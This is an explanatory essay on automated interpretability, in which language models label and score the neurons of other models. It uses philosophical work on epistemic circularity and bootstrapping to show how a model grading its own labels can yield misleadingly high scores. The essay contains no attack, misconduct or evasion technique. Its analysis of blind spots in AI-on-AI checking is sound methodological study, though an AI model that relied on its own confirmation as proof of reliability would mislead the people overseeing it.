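# Epistemic circularity and bootstrapping when AI models explain and check the internals of other models

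## How one AI model explains another, and how the explanation is scored

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to explain what happens inside another. A large language model has too many internal parts for people to inspect by hand, so researchers have a second language model write a short description of each part, and they often have a language model score the descriptions as well. This practice raises an old problem in the theory of knowledge. An argument that a source is reliable is epistemically circular when its premises come from that source, as when a court believes a witness is honest because he testified that he is. In bootstrapping, a related problem, someone compiles a source's track record by counting its own outputs as the truth, then concludes from the clean record that the source is reliable. Whether a good score for a machine-written explanation is circular or bootstrapped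 evidence depends on how the score is produced.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is one position in such a list. Its activation is near zero on many texts and high on some. The obvious way to find out what a neuron stands for is to look at the texts where its activation is high.

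This does not work well for most neurons, because unrelated texts activate the same neuron. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For example, in *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compressed one layer of a small story-writing model into a narrower layer, where they found a neuron that mixed four unrelated patterns, including body-part words after "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

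A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to separate such mixtures. Its encoder turns each list of activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original from the few non-zero entries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used autoencoders whose longer lists had up to 262,000 entries, with fewer than 60 non-zero at a time. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and people often find these directions easier to understand than neurons. A feature, in the wide sense, is any neuron or direction that researchers explain as one unit.

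The directions may not be units the model really uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer whose true units they knew. On average, the learned direction closest to a true one had a cosine similarity of 0.465 with it, where 1 means identical. A label can therefore correctly describe a feature that is partly a product of the autoencoder.

### Two things an explanation can claim

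Automated interpretability involves three roles. The subject model is the one whose internals are being studied. The explainer model writes an explanation, also called a label, which is usually a phrase or a sentence. The judge model scores the explanation. The roles don't require three different models, and the explainer and judge are often the same one.

Explanations also differ in whether they make an activity claim, about when a feature is active ("this neuron is active on full stops"), or a role claim, about what the feature does in producing the model's output. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, so the same activity claim can fit entirely different roles.

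A feature's effect on the model's output can also be easier to describe than the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they could find no simple description of the texts on which it is active.

Testing a role claim requires intervening, which means changing the feature and observing the output. Korznikov and colleagues did this with a neuron tied to hunger. Before the change, the subject model was almost certain to continue "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". When they forced the neuron to a strongly negative value, the probability of "eat" fell sharply and that of verbs such as "spin" and "point" rose. Most scores in the literature involve no intervention, so they are evidence about activity claims only.

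### From recorded activity to a score

Researchers usually start by running a large body of text through the subject model and recording where each feature is active. For each feature, they then pick a set of excerpts where it was active, mark the active tokens, and ask the explainer to describe what the excerpts have in common. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of text and gave their explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70b, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each per feature.

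The explainer's labels depend on which excerpts it receives. Labels based only on the strongest activations were short and specific but described weaker activity poorly. Using excerpts from the whole range of activations produced labels that covered more of that range but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

The judge then receives the label and a new set of texts, without the recorded activity, and uses the label to predict where the feature will be active. Researchers compare the predictions with the recorded activity and score the label by how closely the two agree.

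In simulation scoring the judge predicts a number for every token. Write $s_t$ for the predicted activation at token $t$, $a_t$ for the recorded one, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ for the averages. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two series:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to changes in the recorded activations, and a score of 0 means that the two have no linear relation. Suppose the recorded activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0. A judge that predicts 0, 0, 5, 0 scores 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the judge also wrongly predicts 5 on the second token, giving 0, 5, 5, 0, the score falls to about 0.58.

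Detection scoring asks for less. The judge receives $n$ whole texts and answers yes or no for each: is the feature active somewhere in this text? With $\hat{y}_i$ for the answer on text $i$ and $y_i$ for the record, the score is the share of correct answers:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

If half of the texts are active and half silent, guessing scores 0.5 on average. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "detection" for a different statistic, an AUC, which measures how well the judge's answers separate active from silent texts. Chance is also 0.5 for an AUC, but other values are not necessarily equivalent across the two scales.

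Detection has largely replaced simulation because it is cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70b would cost $588 by detection and $18,700 by token-by-token simulation.

Either way, the score depends heavily on the silent texts. EleutherAI, a research group, discusses a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but a handful of randomly drawn silent texts will probably not contain "stop" at all, in which case the judge makes no mistakes. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a worse variant, a feature active on "Tom" only after "Hello". According to the paper, if the collection of texts never has "Tom" without "Hello" before it, the explainer will miss the condition and the label will still get a perfect score. The paper also reports an informal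 check that turned labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the recorded activity. About half of the labels were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

### GPT-4 on GPT-2, and what came after

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, as both explainer and judge. The model it explained was GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and has 1.5 billion parameters. They published a label and a simulation score for each of its 307,200 neurons.

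Most of the scores were low. *Automated Interpretability*, lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average of 0.147 for layer 10, even though the test set included the texts with the strongest activity. Scores fell in deeper layers and in larger subject models. OpenAI reported that more than a thousand neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, meaning that "according to GPT-4" they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. OpenAI added that most of these neurons were not very interesting and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans.

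Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their labels describe only a correlation between text and a neuron's activity. Even a high-scoring label could therefore fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, and the labels don't describe the neuron's downstream effects. The team also devised an interventional score, which replaces the real activations inside the subject model with the judge's predictions and measures the change in output. Because this took a lot of compute, they mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy.

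Within months, an outside audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), tested the labels of 300 neurons drawn from those with scores of at least 0.8. It used sentences chosen to expose both false positives and false negatives. The neurons were active 64% of the time when a sentence fitted their label, and the labels covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active.

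How can a label with a score above 0.8 be wrong so often? Huang and colleagues traced it to the test set of ten excerpts, five with top activity and five at random. Take a neuron that is active only on "2000" and a label that reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong, but the error shows only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of the corpus does, the chance of that is

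$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With one excerpt in a thousand, the test catches the error about once in 200 attempts.

They also tested claims about a neuron's role by copying its value from one prompt into another and checking whether the output changed as the label implied. On most tasks, neurons picked by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as neurons picked at random. However, the team found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the output as expected, which weakens this evidence against the labels. Part of the problem may be using single neurons as the unit of explanation.

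Since 2023, features from sparse autoencoders have replaced raw neurons in much of this work, and detection and its variants have replaced simulation. Some newer methods score an explanation by how closely a model can rebuild the activation from its text. Other researchers now revise explanations instead of generating them in a single pass. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), a language model proposes several explanations of a feature, writes twelve prompts that should activate it and twelve matched prompts that should not, runs them through the subject model, and revises the explanations. A revised explanation ranked highest for 64% of features when GPT-4o-mini ran the process and for 83% when Claude 4 Sonnet did.

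Those percentages can mislead because the original label competes against every revision. The paper's ranking for one feature includes four revisions, so if all five labels were equally good, the revisions would still get 80% of the wins. The better argument for the method is that matched prompts can catch errors that random silent texts miss.

### Labels and scores from one small model

The older design is still widely used. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a typical example, studies how reasoning models differ from the models they were built from. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to write each label and then to pick out the five active texts among ten.

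Korznikov and colleagues used the same model in the same double role. They studied a five-layer transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on simple children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time, a restriction meant to make every neuron specialise. To test whether it did, they picked 100 neurons at random. GPT-4o-mini described the texts on which each neuron was most active, then used only that description to classify 20 held-out texts, 10 on which the neuron was active and 10 on which it was silent. The score is the average accuracy over the 100 neurons. They repeated the test on ordinary "dense" models, which have no limit on the number of active neurons.

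| Subject model | Detection score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse transformer | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same quality of text prediction | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, smallest | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | – |

GPT-4o-mini classified about 17 of 20 texts correctly for the average sparse neuron and about 11 of 20 for a neuron of the smallest dense model. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and it remains when the sparse model is compared with a dense model of equal width, so sparsity has clearly changed something that the test detects. However, a subject model with random weights would be a more demanding comparison than guessing.

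The average score is also more stable than the individual scores behind it. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly on different random draws of text from one corpus, using two other subject models. Stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores on one model and 7% on the other. Averages over many features, however, hardly changed from one corpus to the next. A reader can therefore put some trust in 0.866 as a figure for the whole model, but very little in any single neuron's score. Van der Ben and colleagues state that they measured consistency, and a test can be consistent without measuring the right thing.

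Korznikov and colleagues rely on earlier work as evidence that the test measures the right thing. In their words, that work found it to "align closely with human assessments". In one of the studies they cite, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels and found a real but loose relation between those ratings and detection scores, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 sparse neurons themselves and could name a specific pattern for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. This supports the view that the neurons are readable, but it doesn't measure the quality of the labels that GPT-4o-mini wrote.

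The activation of the neuron for morals peaks at about 0.25 on "lesson", in phrases like "learned a hard lesson", and reaches about 0.02 on "that" in "learned that". Active texts were sampled in proportion to the strength of activation, so a text of the strong kind was roughly ten times as likely to enter the test as one of the weak kind. A label that read simply "the word lesson" would probably have scored very well, despite missing the weak kind.

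GPT-4o-mini's answers are scored against the sparse transformer's recorded activity, which GPT-4o-mini did not produce. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels and was also the only model to interpret them. Suppose it habitually uses "sarcasm" to mean exaggeration. It would label an exaggeration neuron "sarcasm", pick out the exaggerated texts when given that label, and get a perfect score, even though any human reader would consider the label false. This is a shared misreading, an error by the explainer that the judge misses because it makes the same error. The possibility of shared misreadings leaves open whether a score of 0.866 shows that the labels are true, and what evidence besides GPT-4o-mini's own judgment could show it.

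## Writing out the argument that an explainer model is reliable

Korznikov and colleagues used their score of 0.866 as evidence that sparse neurons are easy to describe. Concluding that GPT-4o-mini describes them correctly requires an additional argument. Anyone judging that conclusion should first write the argument out in numbered steps and note where each step comes from.

### From the score to the explainer

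| Step | Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each of 100 randomly chosen neurons was active on ten of its test texts and silent on ten others. | Recorded activations of the subject model |
| 2 | GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each neuron. | Saved output of the explainer |
| 3 | Given only the label, GPT-4o-mini sorted the 20 texts into active and silent. | Saved output of the judge |
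| 4 | The answers matched the recorded activity 86.6% of the time. | A count, from steps 1 and 3 |
| 5 | If a judge can predict a neuron's activity from a label, the label is true of that neuron. | An assumed rule |
| 6 | So most of the 100 labels are true. | Inference from steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | So GPT-4o-mini is a reliable explainer of this model's neurons. | Generalisation from a random sample |

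Steps 1 to 4 don't depend on GPT-4o-mini being right about anything. The activations are measurements of the subject model. Steps 2 and 3 are true as long as GPT-4o-mini produced the labels and answers, even if those labels and answers are wrong. Step 4 is a count of the answers that matched the record, which was 1,732 out of 2,000 (20 texts for each of 100 neurons).

No measurement in the experiment supports step 5, which combines two assumptions:

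- **Coverage:** the label fits the neuron's activity on other texts as well as it does on the 20 in the test. The overbroad label "the years 2000 and 2001" fails here.
- **Wording:** GPT-4o-mini understands the label as a human reader would. A shared misreading, such as "sarcasm" for exaggeration, would make this false while leaving steps 1 to 4 true.

Step 6 needs care because 0.866 is an average. Every label might be right for about 17 texts in 20, in which case perhaps none is exactly true. Or 73 labels might be perfect and the other 27 useless, leaving the judge to guess on those, which would give nearly the same average (0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.865). Step 7 is ordinary sampling, but it extends the result only to other neurons in the same model on children's stories.

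### Alston's track-record argument

Philosophers have long asked whether people can show that their own faculties are reliable without relying on those faculties. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) took sense perception as his main example. He called a source of beliefs reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it, so a reliable source may still fail in far-fetched situations.

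The simplest argument for the reliability of perception is a track record:

1. At one time, someone formed the perceptual belief that $p_1$, and $p_1$ is true.
2. At another time, someone formed the perceptual belief that $p_2$, and $p_2$ is true.
3. The list continues in this way, and nearly all the beliefs on it are true.
4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

Suppose the first belief is that a goldfinch is outside the kitchen window. To find out whether it is true, someone has to look. A camera could record the scene and a second instrument could read the photographs, but someone would still have to look at the result. Alston found the same pattern in less direct arguments, such as the argument that perception is reliable because it lets people make successful predictions. People find out that the predictions succeeded by looking.

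Alston's track-record argument concludes that perception is reliable from premises that come from perception itself, a fault he named epistemic circularity. The conclusion is not one of the premises, so the argument avoids what he called logical circularity, which would make it worthless as a proof.

Alston's answer was that they assume the conclusion in practice, even though it isn't a premise. A person who believes there is a tree in front of her because she sees one may never have considered whether sight is reliable, but she acts as if it is. If someone keeps asking why she accepts the premises, she will eventually have to appeal to the reliability of sight. A person who really doubted that sight was reliable would reject the premises and so could not rationally accept the argument.

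Each premise in the track record combines two claims, that someone formed a belief and that the belief was true. The argument is circular because it relies on perception to establish the second claim. In the argument about GPT-4o-mini, the judge's answer takes the place of the belief, and the recorded activity is used to check whether the answer is right. GPT-4o-mini produces the answers but not the record, so steps 1 to 4 are not epistemically circular.

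Alston called a source basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he did not claim to have proved it.

### Premise, epistemic and rule circularity

Many writers now call Alston's logical circularity "premise circularity". Goldman (2003), in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, reports that epistemologists use this name to distinguish the familiar fault from epistemic circularity. The related term "rule circularity" comes from attempts to justify induction and logic. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is sound. *NMA Reliabilism and a Methodological Version of the Generality Problem* credits Braithwaite (1953), Black (1958) and Psillos (1999) with the claim that such arguments can be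 harmless, and also lists Van Cleve (1984) as a supporter.

All three faults can occur in arguments about explainer models, as these invented cases show.

An argument has **premise circularity** when one of its premises already states the conclusion, even if in different words. For example, a team might list 100 neurons as "understood", which it defines as having a correct label, and then cite the list as evidence that its explainer writes correct labels.

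**Epistemic circularity.** A team asks GPT-4o-mini whether each of the 100 neuron labels it wrote fits the texts that most activate the neuron. It answers yes for 95, and the team concludes that GPT-4o-mini is a reliable explainer. The premises are 95 claims about neurons, and none is about reliability, but the team's only reason to believe them is that GPT-4o-mini endorsed them.

**Rule circularity.** Step 5 treats good prediction as a sign of truth, and a critic asks why. The team replies that if high-scoring labels are true, they should also score well on a second batch of texts. They do, and since the hypothesis that the labels are true predicted this result, the team concludes that the hypothesis is correct. But this again infers truth from good prediction. The second batch also can't reveal a shared misreading, since a "sarcasm" label on a neuron that responds to exaggeration would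 score well on both batches.

Philosophers disagree about rule circularity because it is hard to avoid in logic. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Boghossian (2001) points out in *Knowledge of Logic* that even the textbook defence of modus ponens, which appeals to the meaning of "if", uses modus ponens at least once. He argues that a ban on rule-circular arguments would leave people with no justification for their basic logical beliefs, whether from reason or from experience.

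However, a rule-circular argument can also seem to show that an invalid rule is valid. Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, considers the rule that if 99.999% of Fs are Gs and m is an F, one may conclude that m is a G. This rule is sensible but not valid, because true premises can lead to a false conclusion. For example, 99.999% of people are not Ringo Starr, and Ringo Starr is a person, so the rule would allow the conclusion that Ringo Starr is not Ringo Starr. Yet an argument built just like the usual rule-circular defence of modus ponens appears to show that the rule is valid. Dogramaci blames the argument's final step, which generalises from an arbitrary case to all cases, rather than its use of the rule.

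Boghossian tolerates rule circularity because people can't reason without logic. That reason doesn't apply to step 5, because people can test whether high-scoring labels are true without assuming that they are. Huang and colleagues did this by writing sentences to fit the labels and checking whether the neurons were active.

### Where the argument relies on GPT-4o-mini

An argument that a source is reliable is epistemically circular for a person if she believes at least one premise as a result of using that source and would not have been justified in believing it otherwise (Lynch and Silva, 2016, *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*). A reader can look for this circularity by asking, for each step, whether anyone would have a reason to believe it without that source.

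In the argument about GPT-4o-mini, only the wording assumption might fail the test, and whether it does depends on how someone defends it.

- If nobody defends it, the argument has a gap but is not circular. The right note beside it is "assumed".
- If the defence is that GPT-4o-mini, when asked, gives a normal definition of "sarcasm" and says that the label fits, the argument is epistemically circular.
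- If the defence is that people's ratings of labels tend to agree with detection scores, the argument is not circular, but it may be weak. Paulo and colleagues found only a loose relation, and they studied different features.

Lynch and Silva's definition applies to an argument as a particular person uses it. Suppose a researcher has read the labels alongside the active texts and can vouch for the wording herself, while her manager has only read in a GPT-4o-mini summary that the labels look right. The same seven steps are then circular for the manager but not for the researcher, so the notes on where each step comes from have to describe the evidence of the person relying on the argument.

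Trusting GPT-4o-mini as a judge may still assume something about it as an explainer, even though writing a label and interpreting one are different tasks. Alston made a similar point about perception. He conceded that someone who sees a typewriter need only assume that sight is reliable about typewriters or similar objects, but argued that a full track record would need such an assumption for every kind of thing people perceive. Together, these would amount to assuming that perception in general is reliable.

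His reply works only in part for GPT-4o-mini. The wording assumption has to hold for nearly all of the 100 labels, which means assuming that GPT-4o-mini connects words with patterns in text as people do. An explainer needs that ability, but it also has to spot the right pattern among the active texts, which the wording assumption doesn't cover. The test therefore provides real evidence about whether GPT-4o-mini can find patterns, but almost none about whether it describes them in words that people would understand correctly.

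### Alston's defence of circular arguments

Alston did not think epistemic circularity makes an argument worthless. An argument can justify a belief only if it adds new support. The track-record argument would add none if people had to be justified in believing that perception is reliable before any of their perceptual beliefs could be justified, because they would need its conclusion to accept its premises.

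According to Alston, they do not need it if a principle like the following is true: when someone believes something because it appears so to her senses, and she has no overriding reason to think otherwise, she is justified in believing it. Under this principle, she needn't have any view about whether her senses are reliable. She can therefore start with justified beliefs about goldfinches and trees, observe that they have mostly been true, and infer that perception is reliable. She relies on perception throughout, but she doesn't have to justify relying on it first.

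Alston supported such principles with a regress argument. Suppose that seeing a tree justifies believing it is there only if one also has a justified belief that sight is reliable. By the same reasoning, the two together are enough only if one also has a justified belief that this combination is reliable, and so on without end. At some point a condition has to be sufficient just because it holds, and there seems to be no reason why that can't be the first one, seeing the tree.

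He showed only that circularity by itself does not prevent the argument from justifying its conclusion. To show that the argument succeeds, he would also have had to show that the principle is true.

The defence also depends on a distinction between being justified in a belief and showing that one is. Someone who insists on an argument for every premise will have to defend the principle about perception. Alston held that this principle can be true only if perception is reliable, so her defence of it will include the claim she set out to prove, and the argument becomes logically circular within a few steps. He concluded that nobody can justify any belief by arguing for every premise. Since every argument rests somewhere on unproved trust in eyesight or reasoning, it would be unfair to reject an explainer model because the case for it does too. A fair objection would be that the case rests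 on the explainer itself when other evidence was available.

### What a circular argument cannot do

A circular argument can't persuade someone who doubts its conclusion, since she will doubt the premises for the same reason. Alston accepted this but thought the argument could still help someone who relies on her senses in practice without seeing why she is entitled to, because it could show her that she has reasons. An engineer who already uses an explainer every day might reassure herself in this way, but an outside assessor who has been given no reason to trust it could not.

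Alston later described a more serious limit in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. If perception is reliable, a track-record argument can show that it is, but the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to separate the trustworthy sources from the rest, and a defence available to every source can't do that.

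This seems to retract his 1986 claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconciles the two positions by separating two meanings of "show". Showing something can mean having a good argument for it with justified premises, and a circular argument may meet that standard. It can also mean giving an audience an argument they can accept, and a circular argument fails to do this when the audience doubts the source.

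Requiring stronger justification for the argument's premises doesn't necessarily help. *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification* (Sosna, 2021) presents the problem as a dilemma. If the premises are easy to justify, a circular argument will justify trusting almost any source. If justifying them requires evidence that the source is reliable, the argument needs its own conclusion as a premise.

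The equivalent of the crystal ball is an explainer whose labels are wrong in a consistent way. Suppose one model correctly labels the neurons that respond to exaggeration, and another labels them all "sarcasm". If each model grades its own labels, neither will find any errors. Someone who has only those grades can't tell which model to trust.

### Whether the defence extends to explainer models

An explainer model is not a basic source in Alston's sense. Researchers can record activations without it, read the texts on which a neuron is active, and describe the pattern themselves. They can also change a neuron's value and observe the output, as Korznikov and colleagues did with the hunger neuron. So some otherwise convincing arguments about the explainer's reliability use no premises from it.

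A team can check a random sample of the explainer's labels by other means and draw a conclusion about the rest without consulting the explainer. This answers the strongest objection here, which is that no team can read the texts for millions of features, so in practice the explainer may be the only source for most labels. Alston's definition concerns what arguments exist, regardless of how much work they take. Perception is different because people can't check any sample of perceptual beliefs about the world without using their senses at some point.

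There are several reasons to reject the remaining possibility, that a label justifies belief by default. Under Alston's principle, adapted to explainers, we would be justified in believing an explainer's label for a neuron if we had no overriding reason to doubt it.

The procedure produces a label whether or not there is a pattern to find. OpenAI published a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and the adapted principle would have justified believing all of them until their scores, which were mostly low, became available.

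Alston's regress argument doesn't support the adapted principle either. It shows that some sources must be able to justify beliefs without prior support, but not that every source can. The regress can stop at measurement and human reading, so the explainer need not be one of those sources.

Even if the principle were true, it would apply only where there is no overriding reason for doubt. Huang and colleagues' audit provides such a reason, because they found that this kind of procedure can give high scores to bad labels. They audited GPT-4's labels, so their results don't measure GPT-4o-mini's error rate, but they are reason enough to require specific evidence about GPT-4o-mini before anyone believes its labels.

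A defender might compare a label with testimony instead. People often believe strangers without first checking their reliability, and some philosophers think this is justified. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, calls this view credulism and argues against it. The opposing view is that a person needs some justification for thinking a source reliable before she can justifiably trust it on any subject. Credulists have to explain why someone who trusts a source can't use its own reports to prove it reliable, as a driver might by comparing a fuel gauge with itself. Barnett argues that they can do this only by rejecting very plausible principles about what follows from justified beliefs. If he is right, a label from an unchecked explainer doesn't justify any belief, even about a single neuron. If the credulists are right, the label may justify a tentative belief,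 but the audit is still a reason to doubt it.

### When two sources disagree

Lynch and Silva argue that Alston's position has worse consequences than he realised. Their first argument is that it leaves people unable to defend their most basic principles when challenged. To defend a principle to someone who questions it, one has to give her a reason that counts as a reason by her own standards. If the only arguments for the principle are circular, there is no such reason to give. Lynch and Silva do not regard this as scepticism, since the principles may still be justified. But they compare it to being unable ever to defend one's moral principles, which would be a serious loss for people who have to make decisions together.

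Their second argument uses an invented disagreement. Susan forms beliefs about her surroundings in the normal way. Sally has the same experiences but believes they are all illusions produced by a simulation. When they look at a lake, Susan believes there is a lake, and Sally believes she is only having a misleading experience of one. Susan uses a track-record argument to defend her way of forming beliefs, then notices that Sally could do the same for hers. This troubles her, and she suspends judgment on whether her senses are reliable.

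Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame Susan for suspending judgment on whether to trust her senses, and they show that this verdict is hard to combine with Alston's view. If a circular argument can justify its conclusion even during such a disagreement, Susan has a justification for trusting her senses. Having read Alston, she also justifiably believes that she has one, and nobody can blame her for a justified belief. So she blamelessly believes that she has a justification for trusting her senses while blamelessly suspending judgment on whether to trust them. According to Lynch and Silva, this combination is always blameworthy, so either circular arguments don't justify their conclusions in such cases or one of the other assumptions is false.

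Lynch and Silva do not claim to have refuted Alston, who has a possible reply. His principle applies only to beliefs that face no overriding reason for doubt, and meeting Sally might give Susan such a reason. They answer that Susan could have known all along that rival methods would contradict hers. If the possibility of a rival defeated her justification, circular arguments would be useless to the thoughtful people who need them. This is a strong answer in Susan's case, because Sally has no evidence for her own method that Susan should accept.

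Explainer models can conflict in the same way, for example when one labels a neuron "sarcasm", the other labels it "exaggeration", and each confirms its own label. People can test these labels without relying on either explainer. They can write sentences that exaggerate without sarcasm and sentences that are sarcastic without exaggeration, run both kinds through the subject model, and record where the neuron is active. If it is active on "I've told you a million times" but not on a dry "well done" to someone who has just dropped a plate, that is evidence for "exaggeration". This makes the conflict different from the deep disagreement that Lynch and Silva describe, in which a person can't support her method without already relying on it.

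## Recognising when a source is used to confirm its own reliability

If a team treats an explainer's labels as the truth about the neurons and then counts how many labels are true, it will find no errors, even though it hasn't tested the explainer. The mistake is obvious when stated this plainly, but in a real report several reasonable-looking steps may separate the assumption from the count. Philosophers have studied a simple case of this kind, with a fuel gauge in place of the explainer. Nearly all of them think the reasoning is bad, but they disagree about which step is wrong.

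### Roxanne and the fuel gauge

Vogel (2000) introduced the case in *Reliabilism Leveled* as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge. She has never checked it, and she has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable, but she believes whatever it reads. In Barnett's version she has no other information about the tank. On the first day she reasons as follows:

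1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the reading matches the contents of the tank.

The next day the needle is at a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has recorded ten matches, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Each step looks acceptable. Roxanne knows where the needle is because she looked at it. Her belief about the tank comes from the gauge, which is reliable, so a reliabilist has to count that belief as justified. People who have never heard of reliabilism might agree, since drivers seem to know how much fuel they have without testing their gauges. The third line follows from the other two, because if the needle is at full and the tank is full, they match. The conclusion is an ordinary generalisation from a run of cases.

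Yet Roxanne only looked at the gauge, never in the tank, so a gauge whose needle moved at random would have produced the same ten matches. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and concluded that a theory that approves of it must be false. He stated the objection in terms of knowledge, but *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* points out that it applies equally well to justified belief.

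Unlike people who want to check sense perception, Roxanne has an alternative, since she could put a dipstick in the tank.

### Cohen's two routes to easy knowledge

Cohen (2002), in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, argued that the problem affects not only reliabilism but every theory that allows a source to give a person knowledge without her knowing that the source is reliable. These theories offer an attractive account of how people come to trust their senses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that people first acquire a large stock of knowledge about the world, then use it to discover, among other things, that their sources are reliable. Cohen objected that this would make it too easy to discover that a source is reliable, and he described two ways of doing so.

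One case involves a single belief. A father is shopping for a red table with his son and sees one that looks red. The boy worries that it might be a white table under a red light. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under a red light. His logic is faultless. He relies on a principle philosophers call closure, which says that a person also knows whatever she can see to follow from what she knows. If closure holds and he knows that the table is red, then he also knows that the lighting has not misled him, even though he has not looked at the lamps.

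The other route is bootstrapping, which combines many readings into a general conclusion about the source. Someone who trusts an explainer model can take either route. Suppose GPT-4o-mini labels a neuron "sarcasm", and a critic suggests that the neuron responds to exaggeration instead. A reply like the father's would be that the neuron responds to sarcasm, so it is not an exaggeration neuron with the wrong label. This reply needs only one label and no statistics, and it can easily go unnoticed in a discussion of a single interesting feature.

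Evidentialists, who think that what a person knows depends on her evidence, face the same problem if they allow evidence to support a belief before she knows that such evidence is a sign of the truth. Coherentists think beliefs become justified together, when they fit one another well enough, so a person gains knowledge of the world and of her sources' reliability at the same time. This satisfies Cohen's principle as he worded it, but it doesn't make the knowledge any harder to get, a point the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Van Cleve. A coherentist Roxanne could go through exactly the same steps, except that she would know nothing about the tank until the last one, when she would gain all the knowledge at once.

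The principle can exclude this only if it requires her to know that the gauge is reliable before she can learn anything from it. For fuel gauges, this just means that someone has to check them, but applying the requirement to every source at once could leave people with no knowledge at all.

### Which step to reject

Barnett sets out the reasoning as a chain, so that anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to break a particular link:

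1. On the first day, Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was correct that day.
3. If so, she is justified in believing that it made no errors in ten days.
4. If so, she is justified in believing that it is reliable.

The second link is hard to reject. Justification does sometimes fail to pass from a premise to what follows from it. For example, suppose a wall looks red to someone, but would look the same if it were white and lit by a red lamp. She can't learn that there is no red lamp by inferring it from the wall's colour. But she may have other grounds for ruling out the lamp, and Barnett thinks it plausible that she needs them before she can be justified in believing that the wall is red. Roxanne has no other grounds, so rejecting the second link means saying that she can justifiably believe that the gauge reads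 "full" and that the tank is full, while having no justification for believing that they agree.

Small risks of error add up, but not enough over ten readings to justify rejecting the third link. An author can be justified in believing each sentence in her book without being justified in believing that the book contains no mistakes. But if a reliable gauge is right 99.9% of the time, it has about a 99% chance of being right ten times in a row.

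Weisberg (2010), in *Bootstrapping in General*, places the fault mainly in the fourth link. Under his No Feedback principle, roughly, if a person's original evidence doesn't support a conclusion well enough by itself, she can't get enough support by inferring intermediate conclusions from that evidence and then generalising from them. Roxanne's original evidence is ten needle positions, which give her no reason to think the gauge is reliable. She adds ten beliefs about the tank, all inferred from the needle, and generalises from the combination.

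This gives the right result in Roxanne's case. It also suggests a practical way to test an argument, which is to remove everything inferred from the source's readings and see whether the rest supports the conclusion. If Roxanne had used a dipstick, her ten dipstick measurements of the fuel would remain.

Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, describes a variant that makes it harder to blame the generalisation. Suppose Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. She then needs only one reading to reason that the needle is at full, so the tank is full, so the gauge was right once, so it is always right. This reasoning is just as bad as the original, but it doesn't generalise from cases. According to Barnett, Weisberg responds to an objection from Roger White by allowing that an earlier step may have to be rejected instead of the generalisation, and closure along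 with it.

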